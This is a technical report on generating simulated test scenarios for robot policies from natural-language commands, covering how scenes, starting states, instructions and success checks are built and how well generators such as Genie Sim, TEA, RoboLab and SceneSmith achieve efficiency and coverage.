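# Generating Test Scenarios for Embodied AI from Natural-Language Commands: Efficiency and Coverage

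## What a test scenario is and how one was built by hand

Embodied AI is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with systems that perceive and act through a physical or simulated body, such as a robot arm, a humanoid or a car. A policy is the program, now usually a neural network, that turns sensor data into the next movement. *RoboArena* (2025) describes a trend towards generalist policies, which researchers train on varied robot data so that one policy can do many jobs. A prominent kind is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the robot's movements.

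Developers need to find out where a policy fails. In a blog post on robot evaluation, NVIDIA calls real-world testing expensive, slow and difficult to reproduce. The problem is worse for generalist policies, because a policy meant for any kitchen needs testing in many kitchens. Testers therefore do much of the work in a simulator, a program that computes how objects fall, slide and collide and renders the images the robot's cameras would capture. They can reset a simulator to the same state repeatedly, and failed tests don't break real objects.

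### The four parts of a scenario

A scenario is one complete test. It consists of a scene (the room and the objects in it), a starting state (where everything is at the start, and in what condition), an instruction for the robot, and a success check (the rule for deciding whether the robot passed). One run of a policy through a scenario is called an episode, or rollout.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, write the same thing as a triple:

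$$\mathcal{T} = (l, e, G), \qquad e = (\mathcal{W}, \mathcal{O}, R_0)$$

Here $l$ is the instruction, $\mathcal{W}$ the visual surroundings such as background and lighting, $\mathcal{O}$ the set of objects and $R_0$ their initial arrangement. $G$ is a function that returns 1 if a given state of the world satisfies the instruction and 0 if it does not. The quality of a policy $\pi$ on this task is then a probability:

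$$J(\pi; \mathcal{T}) = \Pr\big[\exists\, t \in \{0, \dots, H\} : G(s_t, l) = 1\big]$$

That is the chance that, at some step $t$ within the time limit $H$, the state $s_t$ passes the check. "At some step" is a generous standard. If $G$ asks only whether a mug is inside the dishwasher rack, a mug that the gripper is still holding there counts as a success, and so does one that tips out a moment later. The person who writes $G$ has to close such gaps. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) presents a simulated dishwasher task with the rule "The dish rests in the rack, hands away", and each half of that rule closes one of them. (The task is also hard. The controllers were general language models writing code for a humanoid, and in 90 episodes they got five dishes into the rack.)

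Loading a dishwasher will serve as the running example. Suppose a tester writes the command "test whether the robot can put the mug in the dishwasher". The command goes to the testing system. The robot receives something else, an instruction such as "put the mug in the dishwasher". Neither sentence settles much about the kitchen, so let three things vary:

- the dishwasher door is open or closed;
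- the mug stands on the counter, in the sink or behind a box;
- the mug is empty or full.

That gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations, each a different test. With the door open and an empty mug on the counter, the robot only has to pick up the mug and put it down. With the door closed and a full mug behind a box, it has to open the door, get around an obstacle that may hide the mug from its camera, and handle the coffee sensibly.

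A policy can also handle each difficulty alone but fail when two occur together. In a small example from Zhou and colleagues, a policy could put a bowl on a stove and could turn on the stove, but it consistently failed when one instruction asked for both. Testing each task separately would have missed this failure.

### What a person had to make

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), a robot benchmark from NVIDIA, gives every object, such as a mug, a visual mesh (the surface that appears in camera images), a collision mesh (the shape that the physics engine uses for contact), a mass and a friction value. Engineers call this package an asset.

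Purchased 3D models can still need extensive manual work before they are usable in simulation. For *BEHAVIOR-1K*, a collection of 1,000 simulated household activities, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) bought scenes and objects from online marketplaces but could not use them as delivered. Joints and buttons were missing, parts had the wrong boundaries, and the physical properties were too poor for realistic simulation. Some restaurants came without a kitchen and some offices without restrooms, so the team acquired the missing rooms separately and hired professional designers to connect them. People then cleaned and annotated all 50 scenes and more than 9,000 objects by hand. They had to list the joints that show whether an object is open, mark the interior volume of objects that can hold liquid, and set the temperature at which each cookable object counts as cooked, such as 74 °C for a chicken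 leg and 58 °C for a squash.

The choice of simulator also limits the scenarios. A full mug requires simulated liquid, which many simulators lack. Li and colleagues estimate that Habitat 2.0, an earlier simulator, could support only 23% of their activities. RoboLab concentrates on rigid objects on tabletops. A simulator that handles only rigid objects can't produce six of the twelve mug combinations unless something else stands in for the coffee.

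The starting state needs a position and an orientation for every object. A mug that overlaps the counter by a centimetre may shoot across the room when the physics simulation starts, and a mug too far back is beyond the robot's reach. BEHAVIOR-1K automated part of this work. An annotator still has to write that the plate is on top of the table, but a program then searches for an exact pose that makes the statement true.

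The instruction takes the least work to produce. To write instructions for *LIBERO*, a benchmark of robot-arm tasks, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) extracted sentence templates such as "Open ..." from a large dataset of everyday human activities with written descriptions, then filled in objects that the simulator had. But the wording is itself a test condition. Yang and colleagues ran π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, on the same tasks with different phrasings, and its success rate fell from 28.0% with the default wording to 15.3% with a vaguer one.

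Writing the success check takes most of the judgement. LIBERO builds its checks from predicates, which are true-or-false tests on the state of the simulation. Open(X) tests a single object, while On(A, B) and In(A, B) test a pair. A goal joins several predicates with "and", and the simulation stops when all of them hold. *BEHAVIOR* (2021), the forerunner of BEHAVIOR-1K, adds partial credit equal to the fraction of goal conditions the robot has met.

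Every predicate depends on a threshold. Li and colleagues recall that in the older benchmark, opening a window slightly could change it from "not open" to "open" and complete the activity. They now define "open" and "closed" separately, so that a window can be neither, and they treat "filled" and "empty" the same way. The mug example uses both pairs, but its predicates still leave some cases undecided. In(mug, rack) is true even if the mug went in full and flooded the dishwasher door. Someone has to decide whether the robot passes in that case, and whether it passes if it leaves the door open, and then write those decisions in code.

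| What varies | Values | What the builder has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Door | open, closed | a working hinge, and the angle at which the door counts as open |
| Place of the mug | counter, sink, behind a box | three collision-free placements within reach, and a box |
| Contents | empty, full | an interior volume, a liquid, and a ruling on spills |

The twelve combinations share their assets, so the builder models the mug only once. But the builder must repeat the placement, checking and trial run for every combination, and a fourth factor with three values would turn twelve scenarios into thirty-six. In LIBERO, a person specifies the objects, placement, task and goal in Python, then converts them into a planning-language file. Yang and colleagues rate the overhead of this method as "high" for a single task and that of their own drag-and-drop tool as "low", though they have an interest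 in the comparison. The sizes of older benchmarks are consistent with a high overhead. *VLABench*, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, lists 34 tasks and 30 objects for the benchmark CALVIN, and 130 tasks and 75 objects for LIBERO. BEHAVIOR-1K reached 1,000 activities with crowdworkers, lay annotators, 3D designers and some help from the language model GPT-3.

Someone then has to check the scenario, which is valid only if it is physically possible and a correct policy could pass it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a set of 1,648 altered LIBERO tasks, describes six rounds of such checks. In each round, the researchers ran every task twice and watched the recordings for blocked paths, objects in impossible places and changes that had not taken effect. They watched 19,776 recordings over the six rounds, corrected the faulty tasks they could and removed the other faulty ones.

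### Why fixed test sets wore out

Because scenarios took so much work to build, benchmark builders tended to make one set and keep it. A fixed set also makes results from different laboratories comparable. Liu and colleagues note that their procedure can in principle generate unlimited tasks, but they published a fixed set of 130 for benchmarking, with 50 human demonstrations of each for training. Their benchmark, LIBERO, became the standard one for VLAs.

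Its tests are too similar to its training material. Zhou and colleagues found the same instruction, surroundings, objects and success check in both. Only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small to see. In the mug example, this would mean training a policy with the door open and the mug on the counter, then testing it with the mug moved imperceptibly to the left and everything else unchanged.

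Zhou and colleagues altered the tasks to find out how meaningful high scores under these conditions were. One instruction was to put the salad dressing in the basket. When they replaced the bottle with a tin of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm still tried to grasp it where it usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd", the robot still fetched the salad dressing. Policies that scored above 90% on standard LIBERO dropped to 0% in some of the altered settings, especially when objects had moved.

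Zhou and colleagues conclude that the policies had memorised action sequences. *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, a follow-up that repeats the observations, says more cautiously that they do not by themselves establish memorisation as the cause. That seems right, since a policy with poor vision might also fail on a moved object. Under either explanation, the practical consequence for a tester is that the standard score did not reveal the failure.

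High scores cause a second problem, which the field calls saturation. When every system passes nearly everything, the test can no longer distinguish good systems from better ones. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports results for 17 policies, with success rates between 63.8% and 98.5% on unaltered tasks. Changes made in the middle of an episode, such as moving the target object, lowered those rates by 26.5 percentage points on average. Two of the policies, LingBot-VA and FastWAM, scored almost the same on the unaltered tasks, at 98.5% and 97.8%, but scored 81.8% and 70.1% under the mid-episode changes.

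A harder test set helps for a while, though perhaps not for long. LIBERO-Plus, another version of LIBERO, alters the camera angle, lighting, background, layout and more. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) cites reported success rates on it of 85.7% for π0.5 and 83.9% for VLANeXt. VLANeXt's developers had tried many designs and kept the one that did best on LIBERO-Plus. *Libra-VLA* (2026) gives 82.3% for a model fine-tuned on LIBERO-Plus's own training set. So the overlap returns through both the choice of design and the training data.

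Yang and colleagues try to separate training from testing by using the simulator only to test policies whose robot training data came entirely from real robots. The best policy, π0.5, completed 28.0% of episodes across 120 tasks, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. But those tasks were also made by hand, and developers could tune their policies to them too. The lasting remedy would be a supply of new scenarios, which requires an efficient way to make them.

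### Generating scenarios for testing

Much of the work on automatic generation is meant for training. VLABench, for example, has an automated system that produces demonstration data for fine-tuning, along with six separate tracks for evaluation. A training scenario usually needs a demonstration to imitate or a reward to pursue, but a test scenario needs neither. An impossible scenario mostly wastes computing in training, but in a test it is counted as a failure of the policy. Skew is also a more serious problem in a test, because it leaves the tester believing that the policy is sound in situations nobody tried, while a skewed training set can still teach something useful.

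Training scenarios must also be kept separate from test scenarios. Artificial Analysis provides five practice scenes per task, then scores each model on ten new ones with different rooms, lighting and layouts. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reserves 335 of its altered tasks for evaluation and releases the other 1,313 for training. From here on, this report deals with testing.

With a generator, the tester writes only the command. A language model expands it into descriptions of specific situations, such as a mug in the sink, a closed door or a full mug. Software turns each description into a scene with a starting state, an instruction and a success check, as RoboLab's automated workflow does for tabletop tasks. The simulator then runs the policy in every scene, and the success checks or another model evaluate the episodes.

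Whether this is a good exchange depends on how much work it saves after people have checked and repaired the output, and on which failures it misses. Suppose the policy under test spills coffee whenever the mug is full. The robot would still pass all its tests if the language model never specified a full mug, if the builder left out the liquid because the simulator has none, or if the success test checked only where the mug ended up.

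## From one command to many scenario descriptions

A generator has to fill in the details missing from a command such as "test whether the robot can put the mug in the dishwasher" hundreds of times, differently each time. Builders can do this in four ways. They can ask a language model for many separate scene descriptions, or for a single program that uses random functions to produce a new scene on every run. They can also keep the scene the same and either reword the robot's instruction or look for other tasks that the room allows.

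Asking for descriptions gives the most freedom. A model asked for a hundred kitchens might hang the mug on a hook, fill the rack with other dishes or add a second mug of the same colour, none of which appears among the twelve combinations. SceneSmith, a scene-building system, starts this way, writing several scene prompts for each task. But descriptions are imprecise about quantities. "Near the edge of the counter" doesn't give an exact position, so a later step has to choose one.

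A program is exact about quantities and rigid about everything else. An invented one for the mug might read, in simplified form:

```
door     = choose("open", "closed")
place    = choose("counter", "sink", "behind box")
contents = choose("empty", "full")
x, y     = random free point at that place
angle    = random number from 0 to 360
```

Each run generates a new kitchen and takes almost no computation, and a tester who records the random seed can reproduce that kitchen. Enough runs will produce all twelve combinations and as many mug positions as the tester wants, but the mug will never hang on a hook. If the model that wrote the program left out the third line, the mug would be empty in every run.

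### How Genie Sim gets from a sentence to a program

*Genie Sim 3.0* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, first published January 2026 and later revised) describes a working generator of this kind, which is part of a simulation platform for humanoid robots. Its four stages all run in one chat window, so the user can ask for changes and each stage can draw on the earlier conversation.

The first component, an intention interpreter, is a language model that reasons step by step and turns the user's sentence into JSON, a text format of named fields that other software can read. The fields list the kinds of object the scene needs, optional limits on their size, colour and shape, and relations between pairs of objects, such as "on", "adjacent" or "aligned". Where the user was vague ("some blocks", "randomly arranged"), the model fills in the missing details from its general knowledge.

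The next stage finds 3D models for those objects in a library of 5,140 assets. Yin and colleagues described each asset's appearance, geometry and use, and converted each description into an embedding, a list of 2,048 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. At run time, the system also embeds a phrase such as "yellow cube" and retrieves the closest assets, along with their collision shapes and masses. This typically takes less than 200 milliseconds. The results are added to the language model's context so that the code it writes refers only to objects that exist. If no asset in the library can hold liquid, the system has nothing to retrieve for a request for a full mug.

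The language model then writes the scene program in a scene language, a small programming language for describing which objects a scene contains and how they relate to one another. The user can also correct the program by hand, which Yin and colleagues suggest as a way around the model's limitations.

Finally, an assembler runs the program, which uses random functions to vary the choice of objects, their poses and the layout pattern. Each run produces a scene graph whose nodes are objects with their size and pose, and whose edges are relations such as "in" or "stacked". The assembler then converts the graph into files for the simulator Isaac Sim. Yin and colleagues report generating thousands of scenes within minutes.

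Those thousands of scenes come from very few decisions by the language model. Applied to the mug, the division of labour would look like this:

| Question about the scene | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Does the kitchen contain a box that could hide the mug? | the language model, when it fills in the JSON |
| Which mug models are candidates? | the asset search |
| Which of them appears in this scene? | a random draw, if the program asks for one |
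| Over what area may the mug's position vary? | the language model, when it writes the program |
| Where exactly does it stand this time? | a random draw |
| Can the mug ever be full? | the language model, within what the assets allow |

Random sampling therefore varies the scenarios only within limits the language model has already set. A tester learns more about what a batch can contain by reading the program than by looking through a thousand rendered kitchen scenes.

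### Changing only the words

Rewording the instruction takes even less work, because the scene, the starting state and the success check stay the same. For example, "Put the mug in the dishwasher" can become "the mug goes in the dishwasher" or "load the cup into the dishwasher". Nothing physical changes, so if the mug is empty, a policy that spills full mugs will pass every variant.

Rewording a command can greatly change how often a policy succeeds. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) ran the VLA π0.5 on LIBERO tasks and tried each phrase on 50 layouts. The policy turned on a stove 100% of the time when told to "switch on the stove" but 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered its success rate by 56 points. Success rates also vary widely across policies. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports rates between 51.16% and 82.24%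 on LIBERO-Para, a test set that paraphrases the instruction but keeps the task and environment the same.

Some rewordings accidentally change the task. Watts and Cui had a language model propose phrases that differed by one edit, and for π0.5 they found 23 sets with a significant gap in success. They removed eight by hand because the less successful phrase used a broad word, such as "bottle" or "stand", that could match more than one object in the scene. "Put the cup in the dishwasher" is ambiguous in the same way in a kitchen with a mug and a teacup. A generator that swaps words without checking the scene will produce such instructions, and the resulting errors will be counted as policy failures.

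A policy can also pass a rewording test because it ignores the instruction. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LIBERO-Plus* that changes of wording had little effect on VLAs, apparently because they tended to ignore the instruction, like the policy that fetched the salad dressing on a nonsense command. Although this seems to contradict the stove result, Watts and Cui found both patterns in one policy, π0.5. Convoluted phrasing cut its success from 97% to 47% on tasks from its fine-tuning data, but on other tasks its success stayed near 50% whatever the wording. They suggest that the policy attends to language only where training has taught it to. A tester can tell a robust policy from one that ignores the instruction by adding an instruction with a different meaning to the same scene. Told to "put the mug in the sink", a policy that ignores the instruction will still head for the dishwasher.

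### Finding new tasks in one room

Sometimes a tester needs to know how a household robot will perform in one particular room, such as its owner's kitchen, and results from many invented kitchens may not carry over. *Automatic Cognitive Task Generation for In-Situ Evaluation of Embodied Agents* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents TEA, a system for this case. TEA starts from a simulated room that has no tasks written for it, and it adds no new objects.

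TEA represents a task as a change from one state to another:

$$\text{Task} = (\text{initial state}, \text{final state}), \qquad \text{state} = (V, E, A)$$

$V$ is the set of things involved, $E$ is the set of relations between them, and $A$ is what is known about both. For example, recognising the mug starts with a mug and a picture of it, and ends with the same mug and picture plus the label "mug".

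First, a simulated agent walks through the room at random while the simulator records images, positions and labels. Fixed rules turn these records into tasks with a definite answer, such as counting or locating objects. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, write the tasks that need natural language, such as navigation commands. The agent then carries out some of the tasks, and what it sees provides material for new ones. Running every task would make the number of tasks grow very quickly, so a filter groups them into five clusters by similarity and keeps one from each.

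TEA can also create new tasks from existing ones without moving the agent. If the graph of a simple task is part of a more complex task's graph, the simple task can reuse the complex task's examples. For example, a question about whether the mug is left of the dishwasher contains everything needed for a question about what the mug is. The system can also swap parts of the same type, such as replacing an object's label with its picture, which turns "find the object with this name" into "find the object in this picture."

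TEA generated 87,876 tasks in two rounds over ten rooms. The evidence for their quality is limited. People checked a tenth of an 848-task test set, or about 85 tasks, and judged them all valid. A valid task may still test very little. One type of task asked how many objects were visible in mirrors, but most rooms had no mirror, so the right answer was often zero. The best model scored 98% on this type, compared with 83% for humans, who tended to count the real objects instead.

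In the kitchen with the mug, TEA could generate tasks such as checking whether the mug is visible from the doorway, counting the mugs on the counter, or finding a way to the dishwasher. Its agent looks and walks but does not handle objects, so if the door starts open and the mug starts empty, they stay that way in every task. Genie Sim does something similar for manipulation, using a language model to write many instructions for one finished scene, along with the files needed to evaluate them.

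### Why repeated sampling gives near-duplicates

He and colleagues also measured how repetitive the generated tasks were. They scored the similarity of every pair of tasks and found the largest subset in which no two scored above 0.8. The share of non-redundant tasks is the size of that subset divided by the total. When GPT-4o wrote the instructions without TEA's method, the share averaged 0.307 over the ten rooms, and in one room only 2 of 108 tasks were non-redundant. With the method, that room had 57 non-redundant tasks out of 108 and the average rose to 0.536, a large gain that still left nearly half the tasks as near-repeats.

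The repetition comes from the way language models produce text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one. Sending the same prompt a hundred times therefore produces a hundred independent draws from the same distribution of descriptions. If a tidy kitchen with an empty mug on the counter has most of the probability, most of the hundred descriptions will contain that scene.

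Training can make the distribution narrower. After a model has learned from general text, developers usually tune it on human ratings of its answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) explains that annotators tend to favour responses that were already likely under the untuned model, even among equally correct ones, so tuning pushes the model further towards conventional answers. The paper also reports that this narrowing is not inevitable and that, depending on the model and the data, outputs can be more varied than the target.

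*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known measurement of how similar a model's responses to the same prompt are. The study sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compared their embeddings. The average similarity within a set of 50 exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, while randomly paired responses to different prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Switching models had a limited benefit, since responses from different models still had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82.

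In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to the same prompt share a topic and format, so they will look alike even when their ideas differ. They found that 20% to 32% of response pairs that expressed different ideas for the same prompt also had similarity scores above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but less than the original comparison implied. The objection also applies to TEA's absolute figures, which use an embedding threshold of 0.8, although the comparison with and without the method used the same rooms and prompts.

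Counting ideas avoids the problem, and ideas matter to a tester. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and people may well choose a river just as often. Still, a generator that repeats one idea this often would be a poor source of rare cases.

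Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model puts 80% of its descriptions in one of the twelve mug combinations and spreads the other 20% evenly over the remaining eleven. Each of those eleven then has a probability $p$ of about 0.018, and the chance that $n$ descriptions miss a particular one is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

With 50 descriptions, the chance of never seeing the full mug behind the box with the door closed is about 40%. The tester would need 164 descriptions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A program that chooses among the twelve combinations with equal probability would need 35.

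Telling the model to be original doesn't reliably fix this. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, including one that cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery. The embeddings spread out, and the most common idea became less common. But the effective number of ideas, a count that gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99 under the poet prompt, not a significant change.

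### Sampling the idea before the text

Another obvious remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that flattens the distribution before each draw. If the model gives token $j$ the score $z_j$, the probability of drawing it at temperature $t$ is

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/t}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/t}}.$$

A higher temperature $t$ makes unlikely tokens more probable at every position. Most tokens in a description carry wording and grammar, so raising $t$ changes the phrasing long before it changes the kitchen being described. At high temperatures, the text becomes incoherent.

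*Intent Factored Generation* (2025), from researchers at Oxford and the BBC, separates the two. The model first writes an intent $i$, a few keywords or a short summary of what it is about to produce, at a high temperature $t_i$. The software appends the intent to the prompt $p$. The model then writes the full response $r$ at a lower temperature $t_r$:

$$i \sim M(p;\, t_i), \qquad r \sim M(p, i;\, t_r), \qquad t_i > t_r$$

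For the mug, the intent might be "door half open, mug upside down in sink, plates on top", and the response would be a complete description of that kitchen. Because every word of the intent is meaningful, one unlikely draw can change the scene, for example by replacing "sink" with "shelf". The lower temperature then keeps the description of the new kitchen coherent. The model doesn't need retraining, because a few examples in the prompt are enough to make it write the intent first.

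The researchers tested the method on 182 programming problems, using short code comments as intents. With one attempt per problem, it solved 30, slightly fewer than the 34 solved by ordinary sampling. With ten attempts, it solved 55 and ordinary sampling solved 48. The method solved 50 with only five attempts, more than ordinary sampling did with ten. These results are consistent with the attempts becoming more varied but individually a little less reliable. The best temperatures were 0.73 for the intents and 0.60 for the code. When the researchers set the two temperatures equal, the coding results were between those of the full method and ordinary sampling. On mathematics with a small model, equal temperatures did as well as the full method, so part of the benefit comes simply from stating the intent.

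Another experiment is closer to describing scenes because its task had no single right answer. Fine-tuned models wrote 15 comments on each of 100 news articles, and another language model judged which comments were similar, to measure variety in content. At high levels of variety, comments written from intents were more coherent than those from ordinary sampling.

None of these experiments involved robot scenes, and two results suggest caution in applying the method to them. The method's lower single-attempt score probably means it would produce more faulty descriptions, such as a mug under plates that no gripper could move. For reasoning tasks, the researchers found the method useful only with a reliable way to recognise correct answers, so a scenario generator would need an equally reliable check that a scene is valid.

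The intents still come from the same model. If "full mug" is very improbable, a higher temperature makes it more likely but doesn't guarantee that it appears. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an alternative called verbalized sampling, in which the model lists several responses with a probability for each and the software draws from that list. A stricter method makes the choice outside the model. *AgentDrive* (2026), a set of generated driving scenarios, first samples a combination of scenario attributes and then has a language model write it out as JSON, while LogicEnvGen works through the possible situations with decision trees. For the mug, such a method can guarantee all twelve combinations, but somebody has to name the factors. A sensible compromise is to ask the language model for a long list of things that could vary, have a person add what is missing, and use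 ordinary code to combine them.

### When the command has more than one meaning

All of this depends on the generator interpreting the command correctly. "Test whether the robot can load the dishwasher" could refer to the dishes on the counter or to every dirty dish in the kitchen. The task could end when the last plate is in the rack, when the door is shut, or when the machine is running.

Language models usually choose one meaning of an ambiguous request and proceed without asking. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, the newest of them GPT-4.1, on a thousand questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When given only the question, they typically answered it more than 95% of the time, and even the models most likely to ask for clarification did so in only about 5% of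 cases. Somewhat newer models vary widely. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, a 2026 paper on underspecified tasks, GPT-5.2 asked the user at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

Genie Sim's interpreter asks the user for clarification when a request contradicts the system's rules. Neither reading of "load the dishwasher" contradicts them, so the interpreter would presumably pick one without asking. Because the interpreter runs before the random functions, every scene in the batch would use the same reading. A batch of a thousand layouts could then look thorough even though none requires the robot to close the door. If the tester gives the same command next month and the model picks the other reading, the two pass rates will not be comparable, and the scores will not show why.

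Missing restrictions are especially hard to notice. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five current models on 48 computer tasks, blurring or removing one kind of information at a time. Without a clear goal, completion fell by 57.2 percentage points. Without clear restrictions, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with those restrictions fell by 73.0. The agents could hardly obey rules they hadn't been given, so the drop in compliance reflects the omission more than any carelessness. A test generator faces the same omission if the tester assumes that the coffee stays in the mug and doesn't write it down.

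The generator can handle an ambiguous command in several ways. It can ask the tester what the command means, since one question adds very little time to a run of several hundred episodes. It can apply a fixed default, as *PlannerForge* (2026), a system for testing driving software, does when the language model omits a value or gives an invalid one. A default is at least consistent, and the tester can look it up. The generator can also keep all the meanings. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained models to list the possible interpretations of a request with an answer to each. This suits batch testing well because the generator has to produce many scenarios anyway, so each meaning of "load the dishwasher" can have its own labelled group of scenarios with its own success check.

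The generator should vary some of the details missing from a command and keep others fixed across scenarios. The tester left out the mug's position because it ought to vary, so a generator that fixes it narrows the test. The tester also left out whether spilled coffee counts as a failure, but that has to be the same in every scenario. Otherwise, a robot that spills every time will pass some scenarios, and its pass rate will depend on how often the generator counted spills as failures.

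## Turning descriptions into scenes a simulator can run

A description such as "the mug is in the sink, beside a stack of plates" doesn't include the coordinates a simulator needs to start. Language models are poor at supplying them when asked.

If a counter's top is 0.90 m above the floor and the simulator measures position at an object's centre, a 0.10 m tall mug standing on the counter belongs at a height of 0.95 m. A model that writes 0.90, the height of the counter, sinks half the mug into it. A scene with twenty objects has 190 pairs, none of which may overlap, and whether two objects overlap also depends on their shapes and angles. Writing out a list of coordinates does not include measuring the gaps between the shapes.

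In *SceneSmith*, Pfaff, Cohn and colleagues (2026) report that earlier systems built on language models often struggle with fine spatial reasoning and leave objects inside one another. Their own agents also tended to choose round numbers, such as exactly 1.0 m from a wall or a rotation of exactly 90°, which made the rooms unnaturally neat. SceneSmith now adds a little random noise to each placement, typically about a centimetre and three degrees for small objects.

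Builders usually divide the work as BEHAVIOR-1K did, with a language model in the annotator's place. The model states relations, such as On(mug, counter), and a program called a solver finds positions that satisfy them. With the relation given, the height is no longer a guess, because the solver can compute it from the objects' dimensions:

$$z_{\text{mug}} = z_{\text{counter}} + h_{\text{counter}} + \tfrac{1}{2}h_{\text{mug}} = 0 + 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95 \text{ m}$$

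Here $z_{\text{counter}}$ is the height of the counter's base and each $h$ is an object's own height. The mug's position on the counter isn't fixed, so the solver can search for a spot where nothing overlaps.

Holodeck, an earlier generator of rooms and houses, uses a constraint solver to turn the model's relations into a layout. I-Design, also earlier, arranges the relations in a graph and then positions objects one at a time, backtracking when no valid position is left. In LayoutVLM, a vision-language model proposes both coordinates and relations, the software keeps those that agree with each other, and an optimiser adjusts the whole layout.

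### RoboLab's loop for scenes

RoboLab adds a physical test and a way to learn from failure. Yang and colleagues start with a theme such as "messy counter" and give the language model the catalogue of available objects with their dimensions. The model returns a scene plan, which lists the objects and how to place them. An invented plan with a mug might read, in simplified form:

```
place-on-base   tray        x=0.40  y=0.10  angle=23
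place-on        mug         support=tray
cluster-around  spoon, box  anchor=tray  radius=0.12
```

The tray is an anchor, a large object that the others are arranged around, and the model still chooses its coordinates. An error in those coordinates matters less, because the solver can move the tray if it collides with something. The other placement types put an object inside a container or anywhere on the table. None of them means "behind", so a plan that hides the mug behind a box would have to give coordinates for both.

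The solver places supporting objects before the things that stand on them. It treats each object as a box and pushes overlapping boxes apart. If the number of overlaps hasn't fallen for ten steps, it shifts every object a little at random and continues. To place an object on a support, it tries up to 20 random spots. To place objects in a container, it divides the container's floor into a grid and places them in the cells.

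Boxes only approximate real shapes, so a mug whose box rests on top of a bowl's box may be balancing on the rim. The software therefore loads the scene into the simulator Isaac Sim and runs it for 300 steps under gravity. It flags any object that moves more than a threshold, typically 2 cm, and sends the model a message such as "Object 'apple' fell off 'plate' with displacement 0.15m". The model revises the plan, and the process repeats.

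The repairs can change what the scene tests. Each error message comes with standard advice to put more objects in containers, stack more of them or choose smaller ones. The solver also makes some changes without involving the model. If a relation refers to an object that isn't in the scene, the solver discards the relation and puts the remaining object anywhere on the table. If the objects meant for a container would cover more than 80% of its floor, the solver keeps only those that fit. A tester who asked for a crowded dishwasher rack could receive a stable scene with a half-empty one. That scene would pass the gravity check, so the software should also compare the finished scene with the original description.

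Yang and colleagues evaluated 100 generated scenes on how good they look, which doesn't show how often the first plan fails or how many repairs a failed plan needs. They compared their method with a simpler generator that laid objects out on a grid in a single pass, without stacking, containers or feedback. They used GPT-4.1 to judge images from both, and it picked RoboLab's scenes in 82% of comparisons. The two methods differ in so many ways that this result can't show how much the repair loop contributes, and images are weak evidence of whether a scene is physically sound. RoboLab's scenes also held about twice as many objects, 26.9 against 13.8 on average, which may have made them look more realistic.

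### The same loop for task code

RoboLab also asks a language model to write the instruction and the success check as a short program. The prompt includes the objects in the scene with their sizes, some example tasks, sentence templates and the available predicates. The software first checks the program's syntax, then checks that the task uses permitted objects and that anything the robot must put in a container will fit. If a check fails, the model receives the original prompt, the faulty program and the error message, and tries again.

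These checks catch a program that refers to a missing mug or requires the robot to put a pan in a cup. If the instruction is to move the red mug but the code tests the position of the blue one, the checks would miss the error, because both mugs exist and the code runs.

Yang and colleagues looked for such mismatches in 812 generated tasks across 59 scenes. The language model o1 wrote the tasks and also judged whether each success check matched its instruction. It rated 76% as fully matching, 23% as partly matching and about 1% as wrong. Full matches were least common for tasks that identified objects by colour (57%) or involved counting (60%), compared with 91% for instructions that joined several goals with "and" or "or". The true rates could be worse, because o1 may have overlooked its own mistakes. Even at the reported rates, about a quarter of the success checks are doubtful, so a person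 needs to review them. Yang and colleagues also say that users must review the generated scenes and tasks.

The generated tasks also used a narrow range of checks. In an average scene, they used 88% of the movable objects but only 29% of the available predicates. Yang and colleagues think the model favoured a few reliable predicates, which probably helped its scores.

### How SceneSmith builds a room

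RoboLab arranges objects from a catalogue on a tabletop. SceneSmith, developed by Pfaff and colleagues at MIT and the Toyota Research Institute, builds whole rooms and houses and makes many of the objects itself. Before writing the scene prompts for a robot test, a language model identifies which objects the task requires and what must not be true at the start. For "put the mug in the dishwasher", the prompts would have to include a mug and a dishwasher, but no mug already inside it.

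SceneSmith then works from large to small. It lays out the walls, doors and windows, adds furniture, hangs things on the walls and ceiling, and finally fills shelves and counters with small objects. Each stage uses three agents, all running on the language model GPT-5.2. A designer places and moves objects. A critic scores the result from 0 to 10 on several criteria and suggests changes, but has no tools to alter the scene. An orchestrator decides whether to accept the design or request another revision. It also saves earlier versions, so it can undo a change that lowers the scores. When a designer added clutter to a pharmacy and the scores fell, the orchestrator restored the previous version and asked for a different approach.

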